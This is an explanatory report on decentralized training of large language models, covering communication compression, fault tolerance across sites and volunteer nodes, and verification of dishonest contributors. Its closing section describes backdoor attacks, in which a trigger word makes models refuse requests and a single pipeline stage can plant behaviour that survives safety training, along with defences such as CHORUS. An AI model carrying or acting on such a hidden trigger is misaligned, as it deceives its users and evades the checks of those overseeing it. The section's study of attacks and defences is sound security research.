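Lidin and colleagues say that SparseLoCo produces better models than DiLoCo does with uncompressed messages. Four of them also developed SparseLoCo, so independent tests would be useful. The Covenant run shows that the method works with 72 billion parameters, but nobody trained a matching model on the same text in a data centre, so it is unclear how much the compression reduced quality, if at all.

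Epoch AI has estimated how much further such savings could go, starting from INTELLECT-1, which used 100 local steps and sent 8-bit values. Sending only a quarter of the values, at 4 bits each, would make messages eight times smaller, so the same connections could support a model eight times larger. That model would also need about eight times as much text, so training it would take about 64 times the compute. Overlapping communication with computation might then double the possible model size. Epoch AI concluded that bandwidth is unlikely to limit decentralized training soon, but warned that many of these techniques had not been tested together or at large scale. Covenant-72B provides some support for this conclusion, since its model is 7.2 times the size of INTELLECT-1 and its nodes synchronized more than three times as often.

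### Splitting the layers between homes

SparseLoCo doesn't let a person with one gaming GPU help train a large model, because every node still trains the whole model. At 32 bits per number, 72 billion parameters and AdamW's two running averages for each parameter take up 864 gigabytes, while a good gaming card has 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory. Pipeline parallelism reduces the memory each node needs by giving it only a few layers.

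The nodes then have to pass activations along the chain for every piece of text, rather than communicating once every 30 or 500 steps. As models grow, however, computation increases faster than communication, which makes this approach better suited to the internet.

To see why, take a stage, the part of the model that one node holds, with L transformer blocks (the repeated groups of layers in a language model). If the model's width is d, each token enters and leaves the stage as a list of d numbers. For a text of n tokens, the traffic is therefore proportional to n × d. Inside the stage, each block multiplies every token's list by tables containing about 12d² numbers in total, so the computation is proportional to n × L × d². Dividing one by the other gives

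computation ÷ communication ∝ L × d

Doubling a model's width doubles the traffic but quadruples the computation. A chip of the same speed then takes four times as long to process each piece of text but sends only twice as much data, so it needs half the bandwidth.

The traffic is still too heavy without compression. Avraham and colleagues calculate that in Pluralis-8B, which Pluralis trained with Agora, a text of 4,096 tokens at a width of 5,120 produces 4,096 × 5,120 × 32 bits, or about 671 megabits, at every boundary between stages. Sending that at 200 Mb/s takes 3.4 seconds. The median computation time on the contributors' stages was about 0.28 seconds, so the GPUs would have been idle most of the time.

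Pluralis reduces the signal a hundredfold by restricting what the layers can produce. Someone describing points in a room normally needs three coordinates for each one. If all the points lie on a sloping board, and both people know where the board is, two coordinates are enough. Pluralis-8B works in a similar way. Each token's list has 5,120 numbers, but the layers can add to it only along about 51 shared directions. The sender subtracts the parts of the list that the receiver already knows and sends about 51 coordinates:

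C = (X − P − T)U

Here X holds the lists for all the tokens, P encodes their positions and T holds a fixed starting list for each token. U contains the shared directions. The receiver computes CUᵀ, where Uᵀ is U with its rows and columns swapped, and adds P and T back to recover X exactly. The same compression works for the gradients sent back.

To keep the layers within those directions, Pluralis builds the restriction into the weights. Each table of weights that writes to the token's list has the form W = ZUᵀ, and training changes only the smaller table Z. The message loses no information, but the model has less freedom than an ordinary one of the same width, with 8.6 billion trainable parameters instead of about 12 billion. Avraham and colleagues compared their run with a data-centre run that used the same restriction, so the comparison can't show whether an unrestricted model would have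 learned more.

The copies of each stage on different nodes also have to stay similar. One block has about 310 million parameters before the restriction, or 10 gigabits of data, which would take most of a minute to send at 200 Mb/s. Agora averages only 5 per cent of the weights every 20 steps, so averaging all of them takes 400 steps.

It averages weights rather than gradients because a gradient is useful only for the step that produced it, while weights change slowly and a slightly old average is still worth having. Nodes keep training during the exchange and then apply a correction:

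θᵢ ← θᵢ + (θ_average − θᵢ,sent)

The part in brackets is the difference between the group's average and the weights the node sent. Adding it moves the node's weights towards the average without erasing what the node has learned since sending them.

Avraham and colleagues used these quantities to estimate the connection speed contributors would need. A busy node might send three compressed signals forward and three back each second, at 6.7 megabits each, using about 40 Mb/s. Sending about 1,450 megabits of weights over ten seconds would take another 145 Mb/s. The total, about 186 Mb/s, is close to the 200 Mb/s minimum that Pluralis set. A less precise number format for the weights would reduce the total to about 113 Mb/s.

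A contributor to Pluralis-8B also needed a GPU with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, such as an RTX 4090 gaming card. Each contributed GPU held four of the model's 32 blocks. To save space on the card, the software kept AdamW's running averages in the computer's RAM, so contributors also needed 80 gigabytes of RAM, far more than most home computers have. Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself on cloud machines.

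Delay mattered more than bandwidth once a contributor met the minimum speed. In Agora, a program called a trainer collects the output of each stage of the model and sends it to a node holding the next, so every additional stage adds a round trip. Agora runs hundreds of trainers at once to keep each GPU busy while other messages are in transit. Wider models would make the delays easier to hide because each computation would take longer, but splitting a model into more stages would undo some of that benefit.

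### Splitting up the experts

Another way to fit training onto smaller machines is to divide a model's experts among the nodes, as Ryabinin and Gusev proposed with Learning@home. In a newer method, SPES (SParse Expert Synchronization), each node trains only some of the experts, which saves a lot of memory because it doesn't need gradients or optimizer states for the rest. Nodes share their updated experts from time to time, so no node has to send a full set of parameters.

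But each expert learns from less text, because it trains only on the data its own node processes. To offset this, SPES merges knowledge between experts early in the run so that they all acquire basic abilities before they specialise. Its developers trained a two-billion-parameter model over the internet on 16 separate GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each, and the result was competitive with models trained centrally on similar budgets. SPES may be practical for a group of universities with a few good workstations each, though these GPUs have more memory than most gaming cards.

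### Reinforcement learning

After a model has learned to predict text, developers often use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks such as mathematics and programming. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at a problem and a program scores them. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above the group's average. Most of the machines can work on generating attempts, which is much easier to spread over the internet than computing gradients together.

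An attempt is just text. At 10,000 tokens, it takes up about 40 kilobytes, whereas a 32-bit gradient for a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 128 gigabytes. The nodes writing attempts also don't need to communicate with each other, so a slow node doesn't delay the others.

The nodes that generate attempts need new versions of the model as training goes on. At 16 bits per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model is 64 gigabytes, which takes about 43 minutes to download at 200 Mb/s. Asynchronous reinforcement learning lets nodes keep working with an old version while the new one downloads. According to Epoch AI, the version in use is often two to five updates behind. The model can still learn from attempts made with an old version, because a correct solution remains correct after the model changes. The training machines run the current model over each attempt to calculate how likely it now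 is to produce that text, which adds some computation.

Generating attempts also accounts for much of the work and can use more GPU hours than the rest of the process. It takes less arithmetic than computing gradients, but a model generates one token at a time, and the chip spends much of that time waiting for data from its own memory.

Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 nodes helped train QwQ-32B, an existing model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The system discarded groups of attempts that all received the same score, because these gave no indication of which attempts were better. It therefore had to generate more attempts for each update, and the nodes generating them used four times as much compute as the nodes doing the training. A smaller set of training machines still produced the updates, and the project depended on Alibaba having already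 trained and published a capable model.

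## Does spreading training across sites make it more fault tolerant?

The chips in a conventional training run work in lockstep, so one broken chip can stop them all. The others finish their share of the work and then wait for the broken chip's results. If those don't arrive within a time limit, the software shuts down the whole job, as Avraham and colleagues explain.

Operators restart the run from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's parameters and the optimizer's running averages. Monitoring software finds the fault, brings in a spare machine, loads the latest checkpoint onto every chip and starts training again. The run loses the time this takes, plus any work done since the checkpoint. If the software saves a checkpoint every T minutes and needs R minutes to find the fault and restart, the average loss per failure is

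T/2 + R

because a failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. With a checkpoint every ten minutes and a recovery time of eight minutes, each failure costs 13 minutes.

### How often large runs fail

The best-known record of failures comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures* reports 466 interruptions in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of them, mostly for maintenance. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. GPU faults caused 148 and faults in the GPUs' memory another 72, while only two CPUs failed. Software handled nearly all of the interruptions automatically, and only three needed significant manual work. Training was running about 90 per cent of the time.

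Failures become more frequent in proportion to the number of chips. The Llama 3 run had one unexpected interruption for every 51,000 GPU-hours. At the same rate, a cluster with ten times as many GPUs would have one about every 19 minutes. If each interruption took 13 minutes, as in the example above, the loss would grow from 7 per cent of the run's time to about 70 per cent. *Fault-tolerant training*, by the cloud company Nebius, cites another study with a similar pattern, in which the mean time to failure is 1.8 hours on 16,384 GPUs and 14 minutes on 131,072.

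Newer chips have not changed the rate much, though Meta may not have counted interruptions the same way for both generations. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Prometheus, the Ohio cluster where Meta trained its Muse Wonder models, ran about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions during those runs and more than 54,000 after later repairs. Meta plans to expand the cluster to roughly a million GPUs working in lockstep. At the improved rate, a run that used all of them would be interrupted about every three minutes.

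Meta has still kept its losses fairly low. Engineers measure them by goodput, the share of a system's potential training work that turns into useful progress. Lee and colleagues report goodput of more than 85 per cent for Muse Wonder's main training and more than 90 per cent for its reinforcement learning. Meta did this with its own chips at one location, so good repairs and fast recovery can keep losses fairly low before a company needs to spread a run across sites.

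Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that these limits are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centres. When a training run covers several sites, its designers have to decide whether a fault at one site should stop the others.

### Confining the loss

An elastic training run can avoid some restarts by dropping the group of chips that contains the fault and continuing with the others. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) also builds fault tolerance into a form of data parallelism for very large jobs. Elastic systems still have a weakness at large scale, because the whole cluster pauses while the software detects the fault and rearranges the work.

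Dividing the cluster into islands that train separately further reduces the time lost to failures. If the cluster that fails every 19 minutes is split into eight equal islands, each has an eighth of the chips and so fails only about once every two and a half hours. The other seven keep training while it recovers. At 13 minutes lost per failure, each island loses about 9 per cent of its time, compared with 70 per cent for the undivided cluster.

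This works only if the training method can do without an island for a while. DiLoCo lets nodes work alone for many steps, but in its original form they all still have to meet at each synchronization, so one missing node holds up the others. In April 2026 Google DeepMind published a version without this requirement. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, put a central program, the syncer, between the islands. They divide the model into fragments that synchronize at different times, as in Streaming DiLoCo. Training then proceeds as follows:

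1. Each island trains its own copy of the model on its own data. After every step it tells the syncer how many steps it has taken, and how much text it has processed, since each fragment's last update.
2. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits until a minimum number of islands, the quorum, have reported. In most of the experiments the quorum was one.
3. The syncer fetches the fragment from the islands that reported and leaves out any that are too slow or have failed.
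4. It combines their changes into a weighted average and applies the outer update.
5. It sends the new fragment to all the islands, which overwrite their own versions and carry on.

The islands train without waiting for the syncer or for each other. In the experiments, the model had 24 fragments, each synchronized every 24 steps, so every island sent one fragment and received another at each step.

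The weights in step 4 allow for islands that have done less work. An island that has processed n tokens in s steps since the last update gets the weight

w = n × (n/s)

A healthy island that took 24 steps of a million tokens each has a weight of 24, counting tokens in millions. A slow island that took only 12 such steps has a weight of 12. An island that lost half its chips but still took 24 steps also processed 12 million tokens, but its weight is only 6 because each step used half as much text and was therefore less reliable.

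Another difficulty is that the size of the update changes with the number of islands. Pseudo-gradients from different islands point in almost unrelated directions, so they partly cancel when the syncer averages them. The average of M pseudo-gradients is about 1/√M as long as a single one, or a quarter as long with 16 islands. Douillard, Rush and colleagues therefore average the lengths and the directions separately for most of the model, which keeps the update about the same size however many islands take part. In a test with 16 islands, this raised the average score on image tasks from 28.2 to 33.6.

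### Bringing an island back

An island that stalls briefly can resume with slightly old parameters, since incoming fragments will soon replace them. After a longer failure, it needs a fresh copy of the parameters and the optimizer's running averages from a healthy island, which keeps training while it sends them. The returning island stores the fragments that arrive during the transfer and applies them afterward, so it can rejoin without stopping the other islands.

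When a new group of chips joins an ordinary elastic run, training has to pause while the group receives the current model and optimizer state, about three times as much data as the parameters alone. Decoupled DiLoCo avoids the pause as long as the transfer finishes within one synchronization cycle of 24 steps. It still keeps checkpoints for failures too severe to recover from this way.

Proceeding with very few islands can hurt the model, however. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested this by training a two-billion-parameter model on a mixture of older and newer Google chips, which ran at different speeds. They compared three rules for the syncer:

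| Rule | Goodput | Average score, text | Average score, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight islands | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Proceed as soon as one reports | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Proceed after one reports and a short wait | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Under the second rule, the syncer usually collected work from only one island at a time. The short wait in the third rule uses spare time. If two training steps take ten seconds, and gathering a quorum and synchronizing take six, the syncer can wait up to four more seconds without delaying any island. Most islands report in that time.

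### Failing on purpose

Google DeepMind tested the system with chaos engineering, which means deliberately causing failures to see how a system responds. A simulator generated a schedule of failures for a cluster of up to 2.4 million chips, and the team calculated each arrangement's goodput, or how much useful work it would do. The table gives the results.

| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
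|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided, not elastic | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| Undivided, elastic | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| 2 islands | 94% | 80% | 70% | 54% |
| 8 islands | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 islands | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

Eight islands of 150,000 chips each (1.2 million in total) do as well as one elastic cluster of 150,000 chips, because each island fails as often as that cluster. At least one island was training essentially all the time.

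The company's announcement of *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) compares 88 per cent goodput for the new method with 27 per cent for data parallelism that isn't elastic. Elastic data parallelism reaches 58 per cent, so the new method still gets about one and a half times as much work from the same chips.

The simulation also assumes that each chip fails once a year. Llama 3's GPUs ran nearly six times as long per interruption. A million GPUs with Prometheus's improved failure rate would fail about as often as the simulation's 150,000 chips. If recovery also took as long as in the simulation, eight islands would achieve 98 per cent goodput, compared with 88 per cent for an elastic cluster. The advantage at the sizes companies are now building is therefore much smaller than in the headline figures, though it would grow with larger clusters or less reliable chips.

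To test whether failures harm the finished model, the team trained real models on about a thousand chips while following the simulated schedules. At each scheduled failure, the software removed the matching share of the training batch. A five-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens with eight islands averaged 69.8 on text tasks, both without failures and with the failures expected of 1.2 million chips. Its average on image tasks fell from 58.8 without failures to 58.6 with them. An ordinary data-parallel model trained without failures averaged 70.1 on text and 58.7 on images. The announcement gives one average across tasks for each method, 64.1 per cent for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4 per cent for data parallelism.

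Results were more mixed after the models were trained further for particular tasks. The decoupled model trained through failures scored higher than the ordinary one in mathematics (28.7 against 23.8) but lower on a test of knowledge (18.3 against 21.4). Douillard, Rush and colleagues consider the models comparable overall. They also found that a smaller model's quality was slightly lower with 16 islands than with eight, so there may be a limit to how many islands a run can usefully divide its chips into.

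### Distance

The announcement's bandwidth figures, 0.84 Gb/s for Decoupled DiLoCo and 198 Gb/s for data parallelism, also come from a simulation. Each is the bandwidth that method needs to keep chips busy 95 per cent of the time when eight data centres train a five-billion-parameter model with one-second steps. The 0.84 Gb/s figure assumes each number is rounded to 4 bits, and without rounding Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3 Gb/s. With rounding and five-second steps, it needs 0.17 Gb/s, because each message has more time to arrive.

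The team did train one 12-billion-parameter model across real distances, using eight islands in four regions of the United States: the Midwest, the South, the West and the Great Plains. According to Douillard, the connections between them carried 2 to 5 Gb/s, and training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. It ran at about the same speed as when all the islands were in one data centre.

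The comparison with conventional training overstates the new method's advantage. Douillard, Rush and colleagues call it "somewhat contrived", because they used whatever bandwidth was available, whereas a company planning a large conventional run would reserve much more. The speed of the 12-billion-parameter run is good evidence that islands can be far apart, but the evidence that training survives an island's failure comes from separate experiments with scheduled failures.

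Core Automation, another company, reported a training run in November 2026 across two sites about 9,000 miles apart. A signal in optical fibre takes at least 140 milliseconds to travel between them and back, tens of thousands of times longer than inside a data centre, so the run was a demanding test of training over long delays. But two sites offer only modest protection against failure, because if they are equally large, losing either one removes half the computing power.

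A system that can lose islands during training can also add them. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated a run in which spare computers were available part of the time, as they might be at night. They began with four islands and sometimes increased the number to 16, keeping total computation fixed. The extra islands cut training time by 38 per cent with Decoupled DiLoCo and by 20 per cent with data parallelism. With only one extra island, data parallelism became 7 per cent slower, because sending the model to the new island took more time than the island saved.

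### Volunteers who come and go

In a volunteer network, nodes routinely join and leave during a run (called churn), while a company's machines mostly stay in place. Pluralis recorded 669 joins and 607 departures while it trained Pluralis-8B with 330 contributed nodes over 40 days, an average of one departure about every 95 minutes.

Agora handles this mainly by making each node easy to replace. The trainer programs that pass work between stages keep the data needed to resume, so a GPU node doesn't have to store anything about a piece of text between the forward and backward passes. If a node stops responding, the trainer sends its work to another copy of the same stage. When the copies average their weights, the software excludes any node that takes too long to send its share. A node that fails two of its last three averaging rounds shuts itself down and may apply to rejoin.

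A new node can't contribute immediately. It first downloads the latest saved copy of its stage, which is usually out of date by the time the download finishes. Averaging those old weights with everyone else's would undo some of the model's progress, so for 400 steps the node only receives updates. For another 100 it processes real text to build up its optimizer's running averages, but its results still don't count. Each step covers about 8.4 million tokens, so at the run's typical speed of 170,000 tokens per second these 500 steps take about seven hours, and someone who lends a computer only overnight would contribute very little.

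In tests with a one-billion-parameter model, Avraham and colleagues found that training got worse when fewer than about 85 per cent of the nodes took part in averaging. In a stage with 20 copies, training would suffer if more than three missed a round. Copies that miss a round keep training and drift away from the others. This limit is much stricter than Decoupled DiLoCo's quorum of one, perhaps because Agora takes 400 steps to average all the weights, while Decoupled DiLoCo refreshes the whole model every 24. Training recovered fully once the failing nodes were out of the group, so a node that leaves cleanly may do less harm than one that stays and keeps missing rounds.

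Splitting a model into stages creates another problem, because a node that leaves breaks the chain for any text it was processing. *Go With The Flow* (Blagoev, Cox and colleagues, 2025) presents GWTF, a system designed to repair such breaks. An earlier system, SWARM, could send work to a different node if one crashed during the forward pass, but after a crash during the backward pass it had to repeat the calculation for that text through the whole chain. GWTF uses a node with spare capacity to connect the last working node before the gap to the first one after it, so it has to repeat only the missing part.

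GWTF also chooses routes to reduce delay. It estimates the cost of passing work between nodes i and j as

d = (cᵢ + cⱼ)/2 + (λᵢⱼ + λⱼᵢ)/2 + 2S/(βᵢⱼ + βⱼᵢ)

The first term is the two nodes' average computing time. The second is the average network delay in the two directions, and the third is the time to send a message of size S over links with bandwidths βᵢⱼ and βⱼᵢ. Each node uses local information to find routes that avoid the links that take the longest, so no central computer needs information about the whole network.

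Each new node joins the stage where it most increases the capacity of the whole chain. If three stages can handle two, three and four pieces of text at a time, the chain can handle only two. Adding a node with a capacity of five to the first stage raises the chain's capacity to three. The second stage is then the bottleneck, so the next high-capacity node goes there.

Blagoev and colleagues tested GWTF on models of 300 million and 7 billion parameters, with nodes in ten geographic locations. When many nodes were joining and leaving, it reduced training time by up to 45 per cent compared with SWARM, another volunteer system. The result shows that better routing can recover much of the time lost to this churn, but not how a volunteer network compares with a data centre.

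### Failures with a shared cause

Islands and rerouting work well when faults are unrelated. If eight islands are each down 5 per cent of the time for separate reasons, all eight will be down together for about one second in 800 years. A shared fault that stops them all 1 per cent of the time matters far more. Google DeepMind's simulator drew its chip failures at random, so the near-perfect uptime in its results doesn't show how well training would withstand faults that hit every island at once.

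Software bugs can cause failures at every site at once, because sites on different continents usually run the same training code. Meta attributed 54 of the 419 unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 run to software bugs. A bad update could stop training at every site. It could also damage the model without stopping training, and averaging across sites would then spread the damage.

Chips can also give wrong answers without crashing. Meta (2025) reports that this silent data corruption now affects about one device in a thousand. Some devices start to fail tests only after months of use. Restarting from a checkpoint doesn't help if nobody has noticed the problem. Decoupled DiLoCo's quorum doesn't detect it either, because an island with a faulty chip still responds on time. An open network has to check for wrong numbers anyway, since a dishonest contributor may send them on purpose.

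A coordinator can also be a shared point of failure. The syncer runs on ordinary processors, which tend to be more reliable than AI chips, and Google DeepMind divides it among several machines. If it failed completely, the islands could train alone for a while, but their models would drift apart. Agora depends on Pluralis in more places. One service admits new nodes, only Pluralis's own machines calculate the averages, and contributors load saved copies from cloud storage. If the averaging machines failed, hundreds of volunteers' GPUs could keep working but couldn't combine their progress.

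A high node count can overstate a network's fault tolerance because many nodes can fail at once. If half of the nodes are rented from one cloud company, an outage like Amazon's in October 2025 could take them all offline together. Volunteers who own their hardware may also leave in large numbers if rewards fall or electricity prices rise. Rerouting helps as long as every stage has at least one copy left. If the last copy of a stage is lost, training stops until someone loads a checkpoint onto another machine, even if many other nodes are still running.

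Tolerance for broken chips and lost sites therefore comes from the design of the training system, and a single owner can build a system that has it. Google DeepMind ran every island in its own tests, and it could place them in different regions with separate power supplies. Independent owners add protection against failures of ownership, such as a company going bankrupt or deciding to end the run. But the system then has to handle hundreds of departures that a single owner could have scheduled or prevented.

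## How does an open network deal with faulty or dishonest contributors?

A crashed node is easy to detect because its results stop arriving. A dishonest node sends numbers on time and in the right format, and inspecting those numbers alone isn't enough to determine whether they came from real training.

Some networks pay for work, which gives contributors a reason to cheat. They can save electricity by sending made-up numbers, copy another node's update, or register one machine under several names to collect several rewards. Other contributors may want to damage the model or change how it behaves. An honest contributor can also send bad updates because of a faulty chip or an out-of-date copy of the model. Researchers call all such nodes Byzantine, whether the fault is deliberate or accidental.

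If a network simply averages the updates it receives, one faulty or dishonest contributor can ruin a training run. For example, if 19 contributors submit a change of 0.01 to a parameter and a twentieth submits −100, the average change is about −5.

### Gauntlet

The permissionless Covenant-72B run decided whose updates to use with Gauntlet, a scoring system that runs on Bittensor, a blockchain (a shared public ledger) that pays contributors in digital tokens. A participant called a validator does the scoring. Lidin and colleagues describe a process with these main parts:

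1. The validator runs quick checks on every node, for example to see whether its copy of the model is up to date.
2. For some of the nodes, it measures the loss on a small batch of text before and after applying the node's update. The score is L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ), where Δ is the update and β is a small step size. A positive score means that the update made the model better.
3. It repeats this test on text it had assigned to that node and on text it hadn't. A node that did its own training should improve the model more on the assigned text. One that copied its update from another node has no such advantage.
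4. The results feed into a running ranking of the nodes.
5. The validator picks the highest-scoring nodes for the round, up to a maximum of 20, and publishes the list.
6. The software scales the chosen updates using their median size, then averages them.

The ranking is necessary because loss scores vary a lot from round to round, even for a node that keeps doing the same thing, and because the validator has no time to test every node. In the earlier 1.2-billion-parameter run, it tested five nodes per round but used updates from 15. It compared the five with each other and adjusted their ratings, much as a chess federation does after a tournament.

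The quick checks let the validator react faster. In the earlier run, each node sent two values from every table of parameters, and the validator used them to estimate how many updates the node had missed. A node failed the check if it was more than three updates out of step. Each failure cut part of the node's score by a quarter, so five in a row reduced that part to 24 per cent of its starting value.

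Scaling by the median limits the damage from an update that is far too large. Suppose five updates have lengths of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 1,000. The largest raises the mean to about 208, but the median is still 10. If the software scales every update to a length of 10, the largest shrinks to a hundredth of its size and has the same weight as the others. But scaling changes only an update's length, so it doesn't stop an update of normal size that points in a harmful direction.

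Over the whole Covenant run, an average of 24.4 nodes submitted updates each round and the validator accepted 16.9, so about three in ten submissions went unused. The limit of 20 probably doesn't explain most of these, since the average number accepted was about three below it. The figures don't show how many of the rejected nodes were cheating and how many were slow or badly configured.

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, which introduced Gauntlet, tested the ranking in a simulation with three nodes. The ranking correctly favoured a node that trained on twice as much text and marked down one that had fallen three rounds behind, but neither node tried to fool the validator. The paper acknowledges that the scoring may not detect some malicious behaviour and that a node may send one very harmful update before its score falls.

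### Repeating the work

Gauntlet tests whether an update helps, not how the node produced it. Contributors can therefore train on extra text or improve their settings. The test can't prove that they did the work they were given, but repeating the work can.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the same job to two or more providers. If the results match, the client accepts them. If they differ, a referee with little computing power finds out who is wrong. Suppose two providers disagree after 8,000 training steps. Each has saved a checkpoint every 400 steps and sends the referee a short digital fingerprint of each one. The referee finds the first pair that doesn't match, and the providers repeat the 400 steps leading up to it, this time saving a checkpoint every 20. They then repeat the 20 steps before the first mismatch among those, with a checkpoint at each, which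 identifies the step where they first disagreed. The referee narrows the dispute further to a single operation, such as one multiplication of two tables of numbers, and can do that calculation itself to see who is wrong. In this example, each provider repeats only about 5 per cent of the job.

The client is sure to get the right result if at least one provider is honest, but the referee will accept a wrong result if all of them are dishonest.

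Honest providers also have to produce the same numbers down to the last bit, which ordinary GPUs don't guarantee. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips add numbers in different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote software that makes every chip add in the same order. With it, training a one-billion-parameter model took 67 per cent longer on a data-centre GPU and several times as long on a smaller one. Running two copies of the job on data-centre GPUs would therefore take about 3.3 times as much computing as one ordinary run. The software worked only when each copy ran on a single GPU, so it would not have suited Covenant's multi-GPU nodes.

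A cryptographic proof would remove the need for a second provider, but producing the proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the job itself. For a model of only 125 million parameters, proving one training step takes about 15 minutes.

Repeating a random sample of the work takes less computation than repeating all of it. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which every node publishes a fingerprint of its gradient before the nodes combine their gradients. The nodes then jointly generate a random number that decides who will check whom, so a dishonest node can't know in advance which steps will go unchecked. A checker recalculates another node's gradient instead of computing its own. If it reports a mismatch, all the other nodes repeat the calculation and ban whichever of the two nodes was wrong, which discourages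 false accusations.

Gorbunov and colleagues tested this on an image classifier trained by 16 nodes, seven of them malicious. With two nodes acting as checkers at each step, which took up an eighth of the computing power, the model recovered its earlier accuracy after every attack they tried. The network usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps. If every checker is honest, a node that cheats at every step has about a 7 per cent chance of escaping detection for 20 steps, since (7/8)²⁰ ≈ 0.07.

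This method assumes that fewer than half of the nodes are malicious and that all of them can read the training data, so it wouldn't suit hospitals with private records. It would also take more computation for runs that synchronize rarely. A checker would need hardware like the contributor's for about 20 minutes to repeat one Covenant update, while Gauntlet's loss test needs only a small batch of text.

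A network that relies on an honest majority must also prevent Sybil attacks, in which one person registers many nodes. Gorbunov and colleagues suggest making newcomers prove that they have done honest work for many steps before their updates count. An attacker's influence then depends on their computing power rather than on how many nodes they register.

### Limiting outliers

The network can also skip these checks and combine the updates in a way that gives unusual ones less influence. The simplest way is to take the median of the proposed values for each parameter instead of the mean. *Giskard* (2026) notes that such rules have provable guarantees only up to a certain fraction of Byzantine nodes.

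Median-type rules can fail even when every node is honest. If an odd number of nodes each send either +1 or −1 at random, the true average is close to 0, but the median is always +1 or −1. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) demonstrated a practical failure with a model trained on images of handwritten digits. Half the images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and the remaining digits were rarer still. Median-type rules treated updates from the rare digits as outliers, so the model learned only the two most common digits. A language model could lose knowledge of a minority language in the same way.

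Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that any rule that looks at each round separately can leave a permanent error. Gradients naturally vary, so a harmful push can be too small to stand out in one round but add up over many. Their alternative, centered clipping, starts from the previous round's result, v, and limits how far each node can pull it:

v ← v + (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

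Here xᵢ is node i's message, ‖xᵢ − v‖ is its distance from v, n is the number of nodes and τ is the limit. Suppose v is 10, τ is 2, and four nodes send 9, 11, 12 and 100. Their differences from v are −1, 1, 2 and 90, and the rule cuts the last to 2. The average difference is then 1, so the new value is 11. Plain averaging would give 33. Each node also sends a running average of its gradients, which reduces random variation and makes a steady push easier to detect.

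Centered clipping takes little more computation than ordinary averaging. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the error stays within a limit when up to 10 per cent of nodes are malicious, although the limit is very loose. In tests with 25 nodes, 5 or 11 of them malicious, centered clipping beat the older rules in almost every case. The proof assumes that honest nodes draw their data from the same source and that the malicious nodes stay the same throughout. If attackers can switch identities every round, no method can reliably train the model. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants beforehand, perhaps with identification, but a permissionless network is meant to avoid such registration.

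When a model's layers are split among nodes, bad activations from one stage pass through all the later ones and can make honest nodes look faulty. *SENTINEL* (Mohaghegh Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) puts trusted verifier programs between the stages. Each verifier keeps a running average of the signals it receives and flags any node whose output is too far from that average. A node is excluded after five violations or a single extreme one, but 100 clean steps in a row remove a violation from its record.

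SENTINEL's verifiers don't repeat any training and can run without a GPU. Pluralis, its developer, tested it on models of up to 4 billion parameters and networks of up to 176 nodes. It caught the most damaging interference most reliably, but weaker interference sometimes got through. It needs honest nodes for the first and last stages, an initial period with only honest nodes, and an honest majority at every stage.

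### Hidden behaviours

A dishonest contributor may try to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual word. The model behaves normally on all other inputs.

A loss test can fail to detect a backdoor because the loss is an average. Suppose the backdoor's trigger appears in one text in a million and raises the loss on those texts from 2.5 to 10. The average loss rises by only 0.0000075. Useful training in the same update can easily lower the loss by more than that, so the update would pass a test like Gauntlet's. The small batch used for the test would almost certainly not contain the trigger anyway. Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate, unsolved problem that their aggregation rule doesn't address.

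A contributor who holds only part of a model can still plant a backdoor in it. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) found that a participant who controlled a single middle stage of the model could do this, and that the backdoor survived later safety training in 60 per cent of cases.

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for a defence. In the study, 16 nodes adapted existing models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each node trained a small add-on called an adapter and averaged it with those of three neighbours. One malicious node tried to make the others' models refuse any request that contained a secret word. With no defence, its neighbours' models refused 48 to 63 per cent of these requests on average, even though none of those neighbours had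 trained on a poisoned example. In one setting, the refusal rate stayed near normal for the first 12 rounds and then rose sharply, so an early inspection would have missed the attack.

A defence called CHORUS tests each adapter's behaviour before a node accepts it. One test shows the adapter an example of a refusal and measures how readily the adapter copies it, since backdoored adapters copy refusals more often. The other looks for refusal phrases the adapter has memorised, using the receiving node's own adapter for comparison. All the nodes that received the adapter share their findings. Each test alone missed 8 to 10 per cent of the malicious adapters, but together they caught every one. The refusal rate fell to at most 2.2 per cent, about the same as if the nodes had known who the attacker was. CHORUS wrongly rejected up to 4.7 per cent of honest adapters.

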